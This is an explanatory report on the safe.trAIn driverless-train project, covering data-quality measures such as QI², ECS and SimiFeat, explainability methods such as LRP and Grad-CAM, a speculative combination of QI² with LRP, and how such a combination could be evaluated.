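SimiFeat cannot find a person whom the annotator overlooked, because there is no box to cut out. The earlier cleaning of VOC 2012 had corrected 3,215 overlooked objects, 53 badly placed boxes and 13 wrong labels, so 98% of the known errors were of a kind that SimiFeat cannot detect. An unlabelled person is also especially harmful in training, because the detector learns to treat that person as background. ObjectLab, an alternative that Sieberichs and colleagues describe, can look for such omissions by comparing the annotations with the boxes that a trained detector predicts. However, it takes much more computing time, and a detector trained on the faulty data may have learned to overlook the same people.

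## Combining relevance propagation with data quality measures in the safe.trAIn rail project

QI² and ECS compare the examples in a data set with one another, while LRP explains a network's output for a single image. In the safe.trAIn project, researchers at the Düsseldorf University of Applied Sciences combined QI² with LRP to study how a network processes data internally. Geerkens and Sieberichs describe this work in only a few sentences of their final report and give no algorithm, network, data set or result. The paper that should contain these does not appear to be public as of October 2026.

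### The project and its partners

The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, three months longer than planned. It used the example of a driverless regional train, which must recognise people on the line, fallen trees and mudslides, according to Railway-News' *safe.trAIn project to advance development of AI-enabled automated trains*. The partners designed the system and validated it in a virtual test field. Their data came from RailSem19, a public collection of railway scenes, and from recordings from the test site of the railway company Havelländische Eisenbahn.

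RAILTARGET's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project on AI-based methodologies* gives a total budget of about €23 million for 17 partners. Siemens led the consortium, and its rail subsidiary, Siemens Mobility, was technical coordinator, according to the standards institute DIN. Three TÜV companies, which inspect and certify technical systems, also took part. The research organisation Fraunhofer led the work on methods for showing that AI functions are trustworthy. The Düsseldorf university worked on data quality, explainability and camera optics, and spent about €720,000 on scientific staff.

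Fraunhofer's final report, *Nachweis der Vertrauenswürdigkeit von KI-Methoden für den autonomen Schienenverkehr* (Weiß, Drabek and colleagues), describes example safety cases for two components, one that finds the track in the image and one that fuses data at an intermediate stage of processing. The safety cases, drawn in GSN, focus on robustness, performance, data quality, and transparency or explainability. Combining QI² and LRP could contribute evidence on data quality and explainability.

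### How the partners chose explainability methods

Fraunhofer first collected the metrics that the partners had brought to the project. It sorted them by whether they addressed trustworthiness, explainability or safety performance, and counted metrics based on similar principles only once. Very few of the metrics addressed explainability, so Fraunhofer examined four candidates to fill the gap: contrastive LRP, Grad-CAM, SHAP and soft decision trees.

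SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of tests. An ordinary tree follows one branch at each test, while a soft tree gives both branches a probability. With learned weights $w$ and a bias $b$, the probability that an input $x$ takes the right-hand branch is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

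If the probabilities of going right at two successive tests are 0.9 and 0.8, the input reaches the end of that path with probability $0.9 \cdot 0.8 = 0.72$. An engineer can read the most probable path as a rule.

None of the four methods requires changes to the original network. The table gives the other advantages and drawbacks that Weiß and colleagues list.

| Method | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
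| Contrastive LRP | Separate heatmap for each class; traces the neurons active for that class | Explains one input at a time; fairly heavy computation; unsuitable for some types of network |
| Soft decision tree | Can replace the network or produce rules describing it; works differently from the other methods | Performs worse as a replacement; as a source of rules, scales poorly to complex networks and needs evaluated test data |
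| Grad-CAM | Shows details such as shape and colour; exact for a single prediction; also useful for analysing data | Explains one input at a time; resembles a gradient-based metric the project already had |
| SHAP | Estimates how much each input feature contributes to each output | Very heavy computation; creates a further black-box model |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Grad-CAM is not exact in general, and its cells are too coarse to show the shape of a distant person. Contrastive LRP also needs little computation compared with SHAP. It takes two backward passes, one for the target class and one for all the competing classes together. Computing exact Shapley values for 20 image regions would take $2^{20}$, or more than a million, runs of the network, so SHAP software uses a sample. The linear model that SHAP fits is easy to read, but it is hard to know whether it matches the network.

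Weiß and colleagues call all four methods metrics, but two of them, contrastive LRP and Grad-CAM, produce heatmaps. Before a heatmap can serve as measurable evidence in a safety case, someone must derive a number from it and set a threshold for that number.

Fraunhofer then asked the partners in an anonymous survey which method would be most useful to the project, and passed the answers on to the developers. Such a survey can help set priorities, but it measures what the partners expect of a method, not whether its explanations are faithful. Geerkens and Sieberichs do not mention the survey as a reason for building on LRP.

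The partners also wanted to know how many metrics would be enough. Weiß and colleagues conclude that no established procedure can determine this. They discussed checking whether the metrics cover all the evidence the safety case requires, but this requires a complete and sound safety case. They also discussed checking the metrics against existing standards, but these define only abstract concepts, from which nobody can derive a concrete degree of coverage.

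Starting from the safety case seems more promising, because it ties each metric to a claim. The number of metrics is a poor measure of coverage. For example, contrastive LRP and Grad-CAM are two methods, but both show which parts of an image matter to a detector, so neither would reveal that it relies on the colour of an orange vest. Fraunhofer tried to correct for such overlap, but often could not determine its degree with certainty.

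### What the Düsseldorf researchers combined

Geerkens and Sieberichs describe "QI² Network Analysis" as an extension of QI² from data sets to neural networks, intended to investigate the strategy a network uses to process its inputs. They also report new algorithms that combine QI² with established explainability methods, of which they name only LRP. A separate method uses ECS to make networks more transparent. They list CAM among the established methods for explaining networks but do not report combining it with QI² or ECS.

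The report lists two manuscripts under review. One is about annotation errors in object detection data, so the other, *CRISP – Complexity-based Reasoning of Internal Subprocessing*, is presumably the paper on QI² and LRP.

The researchers say that they tested and evaluated the combination and were automating it and transferring it to other network architectures. They do not say whether they ran it on an object detector or only on classifiers. Elsewhere they say that QI² and ECS enable robustness studies of object detection and segmentation models, but they are describing the two measures in general. The published tests of QI² used artificial data and handwritten digits. There is therefore no public evidence that anyone has applied QI² with LRP to a detector, or that the combination found a fault in the train's perception system.

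Throughout the project, labelled recordings of train journeys arrived late and in limited quantity, which restricted the checks on both data quality and the AI methods. The researchers also used QI² and ECS with another partner, ITQ, to look for strengths and weaknesses in a radial basis function classifier, which compares an input with stored reference points. The measures suit this kind of classifier because they also rely on distances. Geerkens and Sieberichs give no figures for this work either.

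TÜV assessors reviewed the university's methods for data quality, explainability and transparency. Geerkens and Sieberichs do not report the assessors' verdict. They call the review independent, although the TÜV companies were partners in the project.

### What the combination could show

The published definitions of QI² and LRP suggest how a combination might work. The following is inference, and CRISP may work differently.

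QI² needs a distance between inputs. To examine layer $l$ of a network, one could replace the distance between the pixels of two images $p$ and $q$ with the distance between their activations in that layer:

$$d_l(p, q) = \lVert a^{(l)}(p) - a^{(l)}(q) \rVert$$

The output distance would still be 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones. Computing QI² separately for each layer would then show how closely the activations follow the labels as the image passes through the network.

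Suppose four images, two of people and two of signal posts, each have a single activation per layer. In an early layer, the images of people have activations of 0 and 2 and those of signal posts have 1 and 3, so the classes are mixed and $QI^2R$ is 1.2. In a later layer, the images of people have 0 and 1 and those of signal posts have 5 and 6, so the classes are well separated and $QI^2R$ falls to 0.08.

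A low value can also be misleading. Both normalised distances have an average of 1, so the formula for QI² is equivalent to

$$QI^2R = \mathrm{Var}(d_{NRI}) + \mathrm{Var}(d_{NRO}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(d_{NRI}, d_{NRO})$$

Only the covariance indicates whether the activations follow the labels. In a large data set with $K$ equally common classes, the variance of the output distances is about $1/(K-1)$. If all the images are equally far apart in a layer, the other two terms are close to zero, and the result is about 1 for two classes but only 0.11 for ten. A layer that does not separate the classes at all could therefore appear excellent in a ten-class task. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would reveal this, because shuffling removes almost all the covariance and leaves the variances unchanged.

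Even a reliable value would not reveal a shortcut that agrees with the labels, such as relying on a barrier that appears beside every person. LRP could help because it shows how much each internal feature contributed to the score.

Suppose a layer has one feature for a person's body, one for a barrier and one for the brightness of the sky. The network computes the "person" score as the body value plus three times the barrier value, and gives the sky a weight of zero. The table gives the values for three photographs of people. In a weighted sum, the relevance of each feature is its weight times its activation.

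| Photograph | Activations (body, barrier, sky) | Relevance (body, barrier, sky) |
|---|---|---|
| A: level crossing, dull sky | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) |
| B: open track, dull sky | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| C: level crossing, bright sky | (1, 1, 5) | (1, 3, 0) |

A is closer to B (distance 1) than to C (distance 5) when measured by activations. When measured by relevance, A and C are identical and B is 3 away. The relevance distances therefore group the photographs by how the network reached its score, and leave out a difference in the sky that had no effect on the score.

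ECS could use the same distances. With an input threshold of 2, the pair A and B belongs to $ECS_{EE}$ when distance is measured on activations, because the activations are similar and the labels are equal. When distance is measured on relevance, the pair belongs to $ECS_{UE}$, because the labels are equal but the inputs count as different. An engineer who examined such pairs would see that the network recognises people in two ways, one of which depends on the barrier.

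This example needs a photograph like B. If every training photograph shows a barrier, the relevance distances provide no contrast, and the shortcut cannot be detected until someone adds images of open track. The method would also share the weaknesses of the chosen LRP rule. For instance, z-plus maps can be nearly independent of the upper layers, so distances between them would reveal little about what those layers do. Larger scores also produce larger relevance values, so a developer would have to decide whether to rescale the maps before comparing them.

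Spectral relevance analysis already groups images by their heatmaps without QI², so adding QI² would have to offer something more, such as finding images whose relevance pattern is typical of a different label.

An object detector can find several objects in one image, so a developer would have to compare individual boxes instead of whole images and choose the activations that belong to each box. The output distance would need to cover the box coordinates as well as the class. If the detector missed a person entirely, there would be no box from which to start the relevance propagation. These problems may be solvable, but success with a classifier would not show that the combination works for obstacle detection.

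### What happened to the work

CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, rejected both the paper on QI² and LRP and the one on ECS for transparency. According to Geerkens and Sieberichs, the reviewers of the QI² paper commented favourably on its novelty and method. An extended version was under review at another conference, WACV, when they wrote their report. WACV takes place every winter, so the decision must have been made by now, but neither the outcome nor the paper appears to be public.

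The rejections are weak evidence against the methods, because CVPR turns down most submissions. The lack of a public paper is a more serious problem for an assessor, who cannot check a method without knowing its steps, its settings and the conditions under which it fails.

The project's manuscript on annotation errors, *Training-Free Identification of Annotation Corruptions in Object Detection Datasets*, seems to have led to a study that Sieberichs and colleagues presented under a new title at a CVPR 2026 workshop. However, that study examines data with SimiFeat and does not test QI² or LRP. CRISP could likewise appear under another name.

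The researchers had also considered using QI² to monitor a network while the train is running, but lacked the resources. This would be difficult because a moving train has no correct labels to compare with the network's output. The monitor might instead compare the output with the labels of similar training examples, but it would then need a fast way to find them and a way to handle scenes unlike any in the training data.

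A possible collaboration with the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) was to develop the link between QI² and LRP further by about mid-2026. HHI would be a suitable partner because several of LRP's developers work there. No results of such a collaboration are apparent so far. Building on their analyses with QI² and LRP, the Düsseldorf researchers also planned to study the stability of networks with methods from chaos theory, possibly with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology until the end of 2026.

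### What a convincing evaluation would measure

An evaluation would have to show that the combination finds faults that QI² and LRP miss when used separately. This requires a detector with known faults. To build one, researchers could plant a visible shortcut in the training images, as Delzer and Bender did with watermarks, and add wrong labels and misplaced bounding boxes, as Sieberichs and colleagues did.

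The design of those planted errors is a useful model. To misplace a box, Sieberichs and colleagues moved its top left and bottom right corners independently until the box reached a chosen IoU with the original. This let them vary the number of damaged boxes and the severity of the damage separately. An evaluation should also include low error rates, since SimiFeat's high F1 scores depended on unrealistically high ones.

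The methods should also be compared under the same limit on human effort, and the comparison should include splitting that effort between the two separate methods. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a planted fault and reviewers have time to inspect 300. A random selection would find about three faults. Suppose the 300 images ranked highest by QI² contain 40 faults, the 300 ranked highest by an LRP-based method contain 35, and the 300 selected by the combination contain 45. If inspecting the top 150 from each separate list would find 50 faults, the combination adds nothing, even though it finds more than either method alone.

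Fraunhofer's own contribution to safe.trAIn provides another competitor. Its method, Semantic Performance Discrepancy, looks for groups of people whom a network recognises poorly:

1. Cut each labelled person out of the images.
2. Use the CLIP network to describe each person by attributes such as age, gender and clothing.
3. Combine these descriptions with the tested network's results for each person, such as the IoU.
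4. Search combinations of up to four attributes for groups with unusually poor results.

Weiß and colleagues applied this to a pedestrian recognition network on RailSem19 and identified the five groups on which the network performed worst. On CelebA, a collection of portraits, some competing methods found groups with a larger drop in performance, but Fraunhofer's method found groups that were easier to interpret. The descriptions were less reliable for real railway and street scenes than for synthetic ones, especially for subtle features such as posture and accessories.

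Semantic Performance Discrepancy identifies a group for an engineer to test but does not explain why the network fails on it. It can also find only weaknesses that the chosen attributes describe. Combining QI² and LRP would not require a list of attributes, so an evaluation should include shortcuts that the list omits.

When the combined method points to an internal feature, the evaluators should switch that feature off or edit the corresponding part of the image, then measure the change in the detection rate. They should also run the method on a detector without planted faults to count false alarms, and on one with random weights to check that the result depends on training. Repeating the test with different layers, distances and LRP rules, and with detectors retrained from different random initial weights, would show how stable the findings are.

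For the train, the evaluators should use test images from separate journeys, including images of distant people, and report results by distance. They should also count how many of the people missed by the detector can be analysed with the method.
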